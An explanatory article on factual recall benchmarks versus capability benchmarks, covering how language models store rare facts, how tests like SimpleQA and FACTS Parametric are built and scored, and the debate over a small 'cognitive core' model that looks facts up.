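# Factual recall benchmarks and capability benchmarks: what questions about obscure facts measure in language models

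## What fact tests and ability tests ask of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare these models. Some benchmarks test recall of isolated facts, while others contain problems that a model has to work out.

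SimpleQA, a test by the AI company OpenAI, includes the question "In which year was the municipality of Motavita, Boyacá, Colombia, founded?" The answer is 1816. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 SimpleQA questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Motavita has about 8,000 inhabitants, and nothing in the question points to the year, so a model that hasn't stored it must guess, however clever the model is. Other towns in the same department date from 1556, 1720 and 1934. A model that knew only this range and guessed evenly among its 379 years would be right about once in 379 tries.

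The other question, an example from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), uses invented units. Four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the task is to express 42 baps in daps. Converting 42 baps gives 42 × 5/3 = 70 yaps, which is 70 × 4/7 = 40 daps. The question supplies every premise except ordinary arithmetic. Many current models have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate text before answering. This suits the units problem, where only one step remains once the model has written "70 yaps", but no series of steps would let it derive 1816 from the name Motavita.

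### How training leaves facts in a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, illustrate training with a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882 from which several words are missing. The model assigns probabilities to possible fillers, and the training procedure compares these with the real words and shifts the parameters slightly to make the real words more probable. After enough of these shifts, Roosevelt's birth date becomes the most probable way to complete the sentence, although nobody has entered it in a table. Most chat models are trained to predict the next word instead of filling gaps, but the principle is the same. Facts stored this way are the model's parametric knowledge, as opposed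 to facts supplied in the prompt or looked up.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how small models learn facts by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. No attribute could be inferred from the others, so a model had to have stored an attribute to predict it correctly. The researchers tested each person's attributes in wording that the model had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed just by repeating memorized sentences.

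The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal guesser who knows those frequencies but has no information about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models began to link particular people to particular attributes only after the plateau. A model still on it could answer the Motavita question only from the overall distribution of Colombian founding years.

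The models formed their machinery for recall during the plateau. In the earlier research that Zucchet and colleagues summarize, an early layer combines the parts of a name into one internal representation, later layers use that representation roughly like a key in a lookup table, and a final layer selects the attribute that the sentence requires. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a fresh model the attention patterns of a trained one (the settings that determine which earlier words a prediction draws on), the plateau disappeared.

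In the same experiments, as soon as the models had stored facts about some people, they also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in their training data. These results suggest that models develop a tendency to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, at the same time as they acquire knowledge. A model can instead abstain by declining to answer, for example with "I don't know".

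Language models can also lose stored facts during training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. The model learned each fact through many small updates, which gradually decayed unless the text repeated the fact.

To find out what a model has stored, testers have to take away search, documents and other tools. Roberts and colleagues named this setting "closed-book question answering", after exams in which students may not bring notes. Their models' scores on quiz questions in this format rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion.

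*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tests nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training text is public, after searching that text for the answers to two standard sets of questions. On the questions in one set whose answers the search found, versions with 2.2 billion parameters got about 25% right from memory and about 50% right when given the relevant passage. On questions whose answers it did not find, a 1.9-billion-parameter version scored 0.8% on one set and 1.5% on the other, which roughly indicates how a model performs when it has no answer stored.

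### Why rare facts are hard to store

Writers mention some facts constantly and others almost never. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the distribution in web text as steep, with most pieces of knowledge appearing infrequently. A long-tail fact appears very few times in the training text. Motavita's founding year is presumably a long-tail fact, unlike Dante's birth in Florence.

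In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

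A correlation like that could also arise if questions about obscure things were harder for some other reason. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many documents. Second, they found that people who were given the source text did best on questions about the rarest facts. So the questions are difficult for a model because the answers appear so rarely in its training data, not because they are difficult in themselves.

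Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, put the relationship into a formula. They trained eight small models on Wikipedia alone, counted the sentences that mention both halves of each fact, and had the models choose among several possible answers. If x is the count, the chance of a correct choice is roughly

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where α differs from model to model and is higher for models that learn more from each repetition. For the best of the eight, α was 0.12. The formula then gives 12% for a fact with no matching sentence, 34% for one with ten and 49% for one with a hundred. Each further gain takes many more repetitions than the last. Across all eight models, accuracy was 26–33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 matches and 79–89% on the rest. The larger models did better on the rare facts, but on the frequent ones they had no consistent lead.

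Frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and keeps. *LMEnt* (2025) reports models that learned some facts with ten mentions or fewer and forgot some with more than a thousand, possibly because of when in training a fact came up or how the text referred to its subject. Still, early obscurity seems hard to make up for. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports experiments that continued training models on new documents. How often a person or place had appeared earlier was the strongest predictor of whether a model ever learned the updated facts about it. Some rare facts were never learned by any model.

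However, a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the fact. The model may have encoded the fact, meaning stored it in its parameters, but fail to recall it, meaning produce it when asked. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models and found that a model can give Einstein's birth date when asked directly but fail to give it when writing about his life.

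*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment that wrote twenty facts into a model one after another. Some of the early facts later failed the accuracy checks, but the statement of such a fact typically kept 69% of the gain in log-probability it had received when first written. Many of the wrong answers contained material from facts written later. The model had retained traces of the early facts, but newer material interfered with recall. A closed-book score therefore gives a lower limit on what a model has encoded.

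### Two kinds of benchmark and the ground between them

A factual recall benchmark, or fact benchmark for short, tests whether a model remembers answers it cannot work out from the question. A capability benchmark is meant to measure skills such as reasoning, mathematics or coding, with the needed facts given or widely known.

The second definition is hard to satisfy because every problem assumes some knowledge. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) tried to minimize that knowledge in *KOR-Bench*. They wrote 125 sets of rules, including new mathematical symbols, altered ciphers and fictional worlds, with ten questions for each. *KORGym* (2025), a collection of reasoning games, defines the underlying idea, "knowledge orthogonality". The rules that come with a task must be complete in themselves and independent of specialized background knowledge from training. Such knowledge may help or hinder a model,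 but it must not play the central role in reaching the answer. KOR-Bench's fictional worlds are designed so that background knowledge hinders the model, because the correct answer differs from the real-world one.

A model may also state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, for the order of operations in arithmetic, it gave the correct order. But when they prompted it with (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3 instead of 4.

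Many tests require both factual recall and reasoning. One question in SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, the actress Ellen Terry. A model has to recall that he was born in 1817 and she in 1847, then subtract. The subtraction is trivial, so a failure almost certainly means that the model was missing a date. Such questions are rare in SimpleQA Verified, where Haas and colleagues classify 3.7% of the questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as having several steps. In medical or law exams, it is much harder to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a missing fact, a faulty deduction or both.

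Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected 95,000 quiz questions as a reading test, with documents supplied. Their best system scored 40%, against about 80% for people. Kwiatkowski and Collins (2019), in *Natural Questions*, considered trivia already quite easy for computers, so they used real Google queries, which systems had to answer from whole Wikipedia pages. Later that year, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, dropped the documents. Their test, LAMA, had models fill in blanks such as Dante's birthplace, but it allowed only one-word answers. Roberts and colleagues wanted a more practical task, so they reused TriviaQA and Natural Questions closed-book, meaning without the documents. Models were also reaching near-human scores on general language tests within about a year of each test's release, so Hendrycks and colleagues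 created MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, and they estimated that experts would score about 90%. By 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented a harder replacement.

### What a score shows, and what is worth storing

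Fact benchmarks raise two separate questions that people often argue about together. One is what a high score measures. At the least, it shows that the model could produce many of the facts asked for. But larger models store more facts, and if they also tend to reason better, a fact score could be a useful sign of general ability, even though solving problems doesn't require facts like the year Motavita was founded. Shoe size predicts how well children read in a similar way, because older children tend to have bigger feet and read better.

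The other is about design. A model's parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, and a benchmark full of obscure facts gives developers a reason to use some of that capacity for them. A single fact takes up little space. For example, picking one founding year out of 379 equally likely ones takes log₂ 379, or about 8.6 bits. But there are an enormous number of obscure facts, and whether storing them displaces anything useful depends on how many bits a model can store per parameter and what else the parameters could be doing. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, favours a "cognitive core", a small model that gives up encyclopedic knowledge to keep its problem-solving ability.

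Whether a fact score predicts reasoning ability is a separate question from whether obscure facts are worth storing. The score could predict reasoning even if the facts themselves had little use, just as shoe size predicts children's reading skill whether or not large shoes are useful. Obscure facts could also be well worth storing for the people who ask about them, even if the score were a poor guide to reasoning.

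Search tools matter mainly to the design question. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, which suggests that a model need not store such facts. But looking a fact up may not fully replace training on it. Gu and colleagues found that nanochat models, even when given the passage containing the answer, did better on questions whose answers had also been in their training text. The largest of those models had only 2.2 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much this advantage matters in far larger ones.

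## The argument against spending model capacity on rarely needed facts

Storing the year Motavita was founded takes only a few bits, so an argument against it has to be about obscure facts in bulk. The argument has five premises:

1. Obscure facts take up capacity that a model could use for reasoning.
2. Users seldom need any one of these facts.
3. A model with search tools can look them up cheaply.
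4. Reasoning does not depend on having them stored.
5. Benchmark scores push developers to store them anyway.

The first four premises imply that developers should keep obscure facts out of a model's parameters and let the model look them up. Leaving the facts out frees capacity (premise 1), leaves users little worse off (premises 2 and 3) and does not harm the reasoning it is supposed to help (premise 4). Adding premise 5 implies that tests like SimpleQA reward developers for designing models badly. This second conclusion needs all five premises. If storing obscure facts improved reasoning, for example, these tests would be encouraging good design.

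How rarely users need a fact matters only in relation to the price of looking it up. Suppose that a fraction f of queries need a certain fact and that looking it up costs c. Keeping it in the parameters adds a small amount s to the cost of every query, because the model computes with its parameters whatever the question is about. Looking the fact up is then cheaper on average if

f × c < s

If one query in ten million needs a fact, looking it up uses fewer resources than storing it in the model, as long as a lookup takes less than ten million times the resources of carrying the fact through one query. Obscure facts may come up fairly often as a group, but that doesn't change the comparison much, since storing a million of them also takes roughly a million times the resources of storing one. The formula ignores delays and failed searches, and it assumes that the model detects when it needs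 to look something up.

### From wasteful training to a "cognitive core"

Karpathy made an early version of the argument in a 2024 post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Karpathy wrote that models are so large because developers train them wastefully. The standard training task resembles a closed-book exam in which the model is given the first few words of an arbitrary internet passage and has to recite the rest. Models become so good at this that they can recite the SHA hashes of common numbers, which are long codes computed from the numbers. Karpathy thought this memorization was hard to avoid because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. For instance, an article that works out why a bridge collapsed also contains the bridge's name and the date. He expected that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller,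 because large models would help rewrite such text into better training material.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar goal twice in 2025. In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), a live interview at the investment firm's event, his ideal was a tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of context, the text a model can consult while it answers. Users would put their emails, conversations and books there, and the model's parameters would never change. At a conference that June, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), he said that if such a model had access to every tool, it wouldn't matter whether it held the knowledge itself. He called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous" because they make slow, expensive and unreliable ones.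 He said that OpenAI was not about to release the tiny model. He did not claim in either remark that stored facts make a model reason worse.

Shortly after the June talk, *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively made that further claim. It assumes, without giving a measurement, that most of a model's parameters store facts, and it suggests that these extra parameters may hurt generalization, meaning performance on problems unlike those in training. It also points out that thinking modes increase the computation spent on the extra parameters, because the model has to use them for every word of a long intermediate text. According to the post, developers keep building models that memorize more largely because they don't know how to avoid it, since each sentence of training text encourages memorization and improves reasoning at the same time.

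One reader suggested separating knowledge from reasoning by supplying the relevant facts during training. If the text in front of the model already gives Motavita's founding year, the model can predict "1816" by copying it. This removes the prediction error that would otherwise train the model to store the year in its parameters, and more of the remaining errors are ones that better reasoning could fix. The reader also proposed changing what training rewards. The standard method requires a model to give a reasonable probability to every likely next word, which takes a lot of knowledge. Rewarding it for finding one good continuation would require less.

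In June 2025, a few weeks after the LessWrong post, Karpathy gave the idea its lasting name, "cognitive core", and estimated that such a model would have a few billion parameters.

Some arguments for lookup would hold even if model capacity were unlimited. In *Models Are Getting Dumber on Purpose*, the developer Walter van der Giessen (2026) argues that facts start going out of date as soon as training ends, while procedures such as algebra do not. He also argues that errors are easier to find and correct in a document than in a model's parameters, although he grants that a model can still misread a document. The point about ageing applies better to prices and software versions than to historical dates such as Motavita's founding in 1816, which will not change.

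### Does memory get in the way of thinking?

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that training on internet text has two unrelated effects. It fills a model with knowledge, and it forms the internal algorithms that make the model intelligent. He thought the knowledge was probably holding models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly when a task departs from what exists on the internet. People are poor at memorizing, he said, which forces them to look for general patterns, whereas a language model can sometimes recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice.

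One of Karpathy's examples came from writing the code for nanochat. Training a model on several chips requires a routine that keeps them synchronized, and Karpathy had written his own instead of using the standard one. AI coding assistants kept trying to put the standard one back. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that it was reasonable for the assistants to expect the standard routine, since almost nobody writes their own. He thought the problem was that they couldn't abandon that expectation when corrected.

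It is odd for a reasoner to prefer not to know something, and Mowshowitz does not accept that knowledge tends to interfere with reasoning.

He points to star athletes who can recount every play of a past game, and to his own memory of whole tournaments of the card game Magic. He allows that people with near-perfect memories can struggle to pick out what is worth remembering, so a balance may be needed.

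The nanochat example is also weak support for leaving out obscure facts. The memory that interfered was of a routine that appears all over the internet, so a model without rare facts would still have made the mistake.

Memory could also interfere during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and whatever led to a correct final answer is strengthened. A model that remembers the answer earns the reward without reasoning, so it learns nothing about how to reason from the attempt. Developers can partly prevent this through their choice of problems. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 3 billion parameters for mathematics and coding. Before each stage, the researchers removed the problems that the model always or never solved, and during training they gave the most weight to those it solved about half the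 time. This filtering would remove a problem whose answer the model reliably remembers. In any case, the harmful memories here would be answers to exercises, and an obscure fact such as the founding date of a Colombian town doesn't help a model skip the reasoning in a geometry problem.

### Can reasoning do without the facts?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, sees the appeal of a cognitive core. He writes that it seems wasteful to use the parameters that store the order of the kings of England when someone asks which email in their inbox matters most. If an email does mention a king, adding a short summary from a search takes several orders of magnitude less compute.

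Goedecke's main doubt concerns premise 4. People learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and can apply them more generally only after a lot of practice. He suggests that the examples may be "load-bearing" in language models too, so that removing them would also remove the techniques. He doubts that the most useful models will ever be excellent reasoners with almost no general knowledge.

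This objection could mean that a model needs examples to learn a technique, or that it has to retain them to keep using it. Only the second claim would refute premise 4. A student may learn long division from a hundred exercises and later remember none of them. Karpathy's plan already allows for learning from many examples, because he expects the core to come from distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. The larger model could learn from the examples, and the small model could then learn mainly the technique. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they took a model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on solutions written by stronger models. Their result therefore can't show that reasoning would develop without exposure to facts, but it is compatible with a small model keeping the reasoning and losing many of the facts.

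A worked proof or a well-argued court ruling demonstrates a way of reasoning, whereas a table of founding dates demonstrates very little. But it is hard to tell useful text from useless text in advance. Karpathy told Patel that a random document from a training set is usually garbage, such as stock ticker symbols, and that models have to be big partly to compress all of it. Mowshowitz replied that developers could easily filter such text out, so it must be useful, though he admitted that he didn't know enough to be sure. That inference is weak, since the text may be harder to filter out than he assumes, or may do too little harm to be worth removing.

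Mowshowitz's own objection is broader than Goedecke's. He predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong because knowledge and varied context are integral to thinking. He writes that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge "would effectively be kind of dumb". On this view, a thinker uses facts to notice parallels and to sense when a conclusion is wrong. Search is a poor substitute because a model needs some hint of a parallel before it can search for it.

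Talking to Patel, Karpathy conceded that a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head, and said it should keep a "basic curriculum" and do without esoteric knowledge. Mowshowitz accepts that carrying extra information uses computing power and that many tasks need only a "Minimum Viable Knowledge Base". So they disagree mainly about how much knowledge the minimum includes. Karpathy thinks a billion parameters could hold a very good core, while Mowshowitz thinks that is too few for any conversation worth having.

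Van der Giessen suggests that a model should retain broad knowledge but not detailed knowledge, because it needs broad knowledge to interpret a question, choose what to look up and judge whether a source is plausible. His example is the database program PostgreSQL. A model should retain what it is and roughly how it works, but can look up which version added a particular feature. By the same standard, a model should retain roughly when Spain colonized Colombia, which would give it reason to doubt a web page that dated Motavita's founding to 1216, but it would not need to store the actual year, 1816.

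Most of the objections do not refute this narrower version of premise 4, since neither Goedecke nor Mowshowitz argues that reasoning depends on any particular obscure fact. They worry about what a model loses when a developer removes millions of such facts, which is an empirical question.

### How much room reasoning needs

Goedecke also doubts that a small model can reason well. He cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had recognizable patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". If reasoning depends on broad concepts and these need many parameters, a small cognitive core will reason poorly. But this is an objection to small models, not to leaving out facts. If broad concepts need many parameters, developers have more reason not to use parameters for trivia.

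Xu and colleagues, by contrast, propose that reasoning about problems with checkable answers needs relatively few parameters. Under their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, such reasoning compresses well because it consists of a few reusable operations, such as searching for a solution, checking it against constraints and correcting errors. Knowledge of the world compresses poorly, because learning one town's founding year doesn't help a model recall another's. The researchers use the hypothesis to explain why their model rivals far larger ones in mathematics and coding but trails them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that also demand knowledge. The claim about reasoning covers only tasks with checkable answers, so it leaves open whether legal argument or medical diagnosis would compress equally well.

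If Xu and colleagues are right, premise 1 is doubtful for large models. A trillion-parameter model would have ample room for reasoning that fits into three billion parameters, so removing its obscure facts would make it cheaper to run but no better at reasoning. If Goedecke's suspicion is right instead, obscure facts could be taking capacity from reasoning even in large models, but then a small core could not match them. So one can argue for better reasoning at the same size or equal reasoning at a lower cost, but evidence for one benefit tends to count against the other. Xu and colleagues don't recommend stripping large models of facts. They expect large models to keep supplying breadth of knowledge, with small ones as a complement.

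The saving depends on how a model is built. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters for each word, and *A Technique of Pure Reason* notes that this brings some of the same savings as removing memorized facts. In the formula above, s becomes smaller because facts in the unused parameters add little computation. But those facts still occupy memory, which Van der Giessen sees as the main obstacle to running strong models on a home computer. People who want to do that therefore have more to gain from leaving facts out than companies with large data centres do.

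Even a successful core might find few users. Goedecke recalls people predicting that a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, would be transformative on a phone. By 2025, when he was writing, small models had surpassed GPT-3.5 but were still "mostly toys", because larger models had also improved and gave much better results. This prediction about demand doesn't settle which facts a model of a given size should store.

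### What pushes developers to store facts

Karpathy and *A Technique of Pure Reason* both attribute memorization to the way models learn, and neither blames benchmarks. Training a model to predict internet text rewards it for remembering that text, so models would still memorize obscure facts even if every fact benchmark disappeared. Premise 5 is true only if benchmark scores also affect developers' decisions, such as which text to train on, how many parameters to use or which version to release.

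In a 2024 post quoted by Willison, Karpathy imagined training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on a "perfect training set". The model would be very capable by 2024 standards, but it might score a bit lower on MMLU because it wouldn't remember all of its chemistry. A developer who judged models by MMLU alone could mistake that improvement for a setback. The pressure to store facts would be stronger with a test like SimpleQA, where nearly every point depends on recall.

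The pressure may also not be decisive. OpenAI published SimpleQA, yet its chief executive calls using models as databases ridiculous. Van der Giessen believes that developers are already deliberately trading knowledge for reasoning, which they would be unlikely to do if they based their choices mainly on fact scores. He cites recent models that do well on mathematics and badly on factual recall, but this pattern would also appear if developers were simply making cheaper models and training them heavily on mathematics. Developers compete on mathematics and coding scores as well, so the effect of a fact benchmark depends on how much weight they and their customers give it.

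## How fact benchmarks are built, scored and ranked

The pressure a fact benchmark puts on developers depends on which facts it covers, how it scores wrong answers and how much its score counts in public rankings. Designers can choose from a practically unlimited supply of facts, and for four prominent tests they chose partly by looking for questions that models get wrong.

### Choosing questions that models fail

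For SimpleQA, OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write short questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time. Most questions also had to make OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the 4,326 questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and 5.6% of those answers differed from the agreed ones. OpenAI traced half of these differences to mistakes by the third person or the grading program and half to faults in the questions, such as conflicting sources, so it estimated the error rate of the whole set at about 3%.

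The bigger problem was repetition. Besides the 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, Haas and colleagues found smaller clusters, such as eight questions about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about episodes of the cartoon *South Park*. A model that had learned one list of Colombian founding dates could gain up to 2.7 percentage points. To build SimpleQA Verified, they allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, dropped questions whose source websites restrict use by AI companies, and balanced the topics and types of answer. They then corrected or removed questions with conflicting sources, which left 1,073 questions. The final set leaves out the Motavita question but includes one about Tipacoque, another town in Boyacá. They also changed many numerical answers to ranges, so any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is now correct for Lilongwe, the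 capital of Malawi.

These repairs made the test easier, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55.1% to 58.4%. To leave room for improvement, Haas and colleagues then removed another 73 questions that three leading models had all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6%. Removing questions the model had answered correctly would by itself lower the score by about this much. A model that gets 58.4% of 1,073 questions right has about 627 correct answers, and taking away 73 leaves about 554 out of 1,000. The score therefore depends on how many easy questions the designers left in, so it doesn't estimate the share of all facts that the model knows.

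Selecting for failure also shifts a test towards rare facts. Suppose that half of a pool of questions concern facts with about ten relevant training documents and half concern facts with about ten thousand. BLOOM, the model that Kandpal and colleagues tested, would fail about 75% of the first half and 45% of the second, so rare facts would make up 62.5% of the questions it failed. If a designer kept only questions that five such models all failed, and the models' errors were independent, the share of rare facts would be

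0.75⁵ / (0.75⁵ + 0.45⁵) ≈ 93%

Real models fail many of the same questions, so the shift would be smaller than this, but it would go in the same direction.

This kind of filter also keeps faulty questions, because every model is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. If 1% of a pool has wrong official answers and a model gets 70% of the rest right, about 3% of the questions it fails will be faulty. Human checks are therefore most useful after filtering.

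Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) followed that order in *The FACTS Leaderboard* when they built FACTS Parametric, one of four tests in a suite from Google. They began with questions that reflected the interest of many users, then took the least frequent topics among the eligible ones because popular topics would have been too easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions using a search engine, and the researchers kept those where a Wikipedia page in the results supported its answer. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tried the same questions from memory, and only questions that all five got wrong went to three human checkers. The final 2,104 questions include the hometown of the rapper Kevin Abstract, the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene and the name of the harmonica player on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American television series.

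The fourth test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from professional and academic sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The program revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they used the results of models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version solely because of these changes.

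### How often people need these facts

The second premise of the argument against storing obscure facts is that users seldom need any one of them. Of the four benchmarks, FACTS Parametric tests this premise best, because its questions started from what users want to know. It weakens a crude version of the premise, that obscure facts interest no one, because people want to know many things that strong models have failed to store.

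Cheng and colleagues chose the least frequent topics, then removed every question that at least one of five models could answer. The remaining questions are among the rarer ones that users want answered. A question can interest many people and still make up a tiny fraction of all queries. If ten thousand people a year ask about a particular harmonica player, and a model answers a hundred billion queries a year, that is one query in ten million.

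Jackson and colleagues make a stronger claim for their questions, which they contrast with "trivia style" knowledge. They chose fields that together account for 44% of US wages. But not every fact in an important field is important. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm disputed in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Another asks which version of NumPy, a programming library, first accepted an empty list as one setting of a particular function. The NumPy question is almost exactly van der Giessen's example of a detail that a model should look up. Other questions are easier to defend, such as how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis. A surgeon has good reason to know this and may not want to wait for a search.

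FACTS Parametric also gives some support to the premise that models can look such facts up. Its designers included a question only if a model with a search engine had found a Wikipedia page to support an answer, so nearly every fact in the test is easy to find by searching. The suite includes a separate test, FACTS Search, in which all models use the same search engine on questions that typically take several steps. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 16.0% of the Parametric questions, while GPT-4.1 answered 51.5%. On the search test, GPT-5 mini scored 67.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 64.6%. GPT-5 mini therefore searched at least as well as GPT-4.1 despite recalling far fewer facts, though the two tests have different questions and GPT-5 mini is the newer model.

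Like van der Giessen, Jackson and colleagues argue that models need some stored knowledge to search efficiently, for instance to recognize an acronym in a user's question. But knowing where the Arkansas farm is would seldom help anyone search for something else.

### Geography as a test case

Geography has almost endless facts like Motavita's founding year, and two benchmarks show where the argument for looking them up runs into problems. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) contains 14,782 questions about 526 counties in the United States. About two fifths use official statistics, such as a county's median household income. The rest come from local news and local discussion groups on Reddit, and include one about the year a monitoring programme began measuring a glacier in Montana.

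The best model without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 52.5% of the non-numerical questions and 12.8% of the numerical ones, even though any number within 2% of the true value counted as correct. This gap is not surprising, because general knowledge about Montana and a short paragraph of context can help a model guess what a news story was about but will rarely bring it within 2% of a county's median income. Gao and colleagues suspect that the design of current models makes them bad at local numbers. A simpler explanation is that each number appears in very few documents. Their experiment does not test which explanation is right.

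Web search helped much less than it does on SimpleQA Verified, where models with tools score almost perfectly. With search, GPT-4.1 improved from 6.2% to 15.5% on the numerical questions but fell from 47.0% to 35.6% on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5% to 56.8% on the non-numerical questions and did not improve on the numerical ones. (Gao and colleagues give Gemini's gain as 13.6 points, but that is the distance from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without search. The same model gained 4.3.)

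Gao and colleagues point out that search engines have patchy coverage of county newsletters, forum threads and municipal reports. Lookup is therefore not as easy a substitute for storing these facts in the model as the argument assumes. But storage may not work much better, since a fact that a search engine can hardly find is also unlikely to appear often in training text. Search has also improved since these models came out. On FACTS Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 83.8%.

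Many questions about places require both recall and calculation. To say how far Motavita is from Tipacoque, a model needs the coordinates of both towns and a formula for distances on a sphere, and a wrong answer does not show which it lacked. To separate the two, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) built *MultiGlobeQA*, a set of 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories, with answers computed from geographic databases. They tested nine models on a subset under several conditions. In one, the models worked from memory. In another, the prompt contained the facts needed for each answer. In a third, the models had these facts and could also write and run code.

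The best models answered 22.7% of the questions correctly from memory. A program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 28.8%, partly because many questions are true-or-false. Such a program uses only how common each answer is and no information about individual places, much like the models on the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed. It also answers every question, whereas some of the tested models declined to answer most of them.

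Supplying every necessary fact made a large difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, rose from 12.4% to 51.0%, and to 61.4% when it could also run code. But none of the nine models exceeded 68% under any condition, so a model that had memorized every coordinate would still get many of these questions wrong. Böckling and colleagues conclude that computation is the bottleneck.

That conclusion needs some qualification. The models did worst on questions about grid systems that divide the Earth's surface into numbered cells, averaging 11% with facts and code. On 61% of those questions, the model tried to call a function that does not exist in the library, usually because the name was out of date. This is also a failure of recall, but of a fact about software rather than a place. Some models also ran out of room for the supplied facts. When Böckling and colleagues excluded every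 question on which any model had a technical error, the best model reached 75%. A much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also scored 73.4% on a sample of 109 questions, on which the best of the nine reached 64.2%.

In the same experiments, models used 39 to 436 times as many tokens per question when they had to find the facts in a geographic database themselves as when they answered directly. Much of that went on writing and running code. Giving most models the facts in advance cut the number of tokens by a factor of 1.3 to 9.4, which is a better guide to how many tokens the search itself uses. The open-weight models scored 9 to 26 points higher with the database than with a web search.

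### Three ways to score the same answers

In each of the four general fact tests, another language model grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rules have to cover answers that hedge. For example, SimpleQA includes a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a model that names both Weghorst and his teammate Virgil van Dijk gets no credit. AA-Omniscience has a further category for answers that are right but not precise enough, such as "25" when the correct figure is 24.8.

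Suppose that a test has N questions, and that a model answers c correctly and i incorrectly and abstains on the rest. The simplest score is accuracy:

accuracy = c / N

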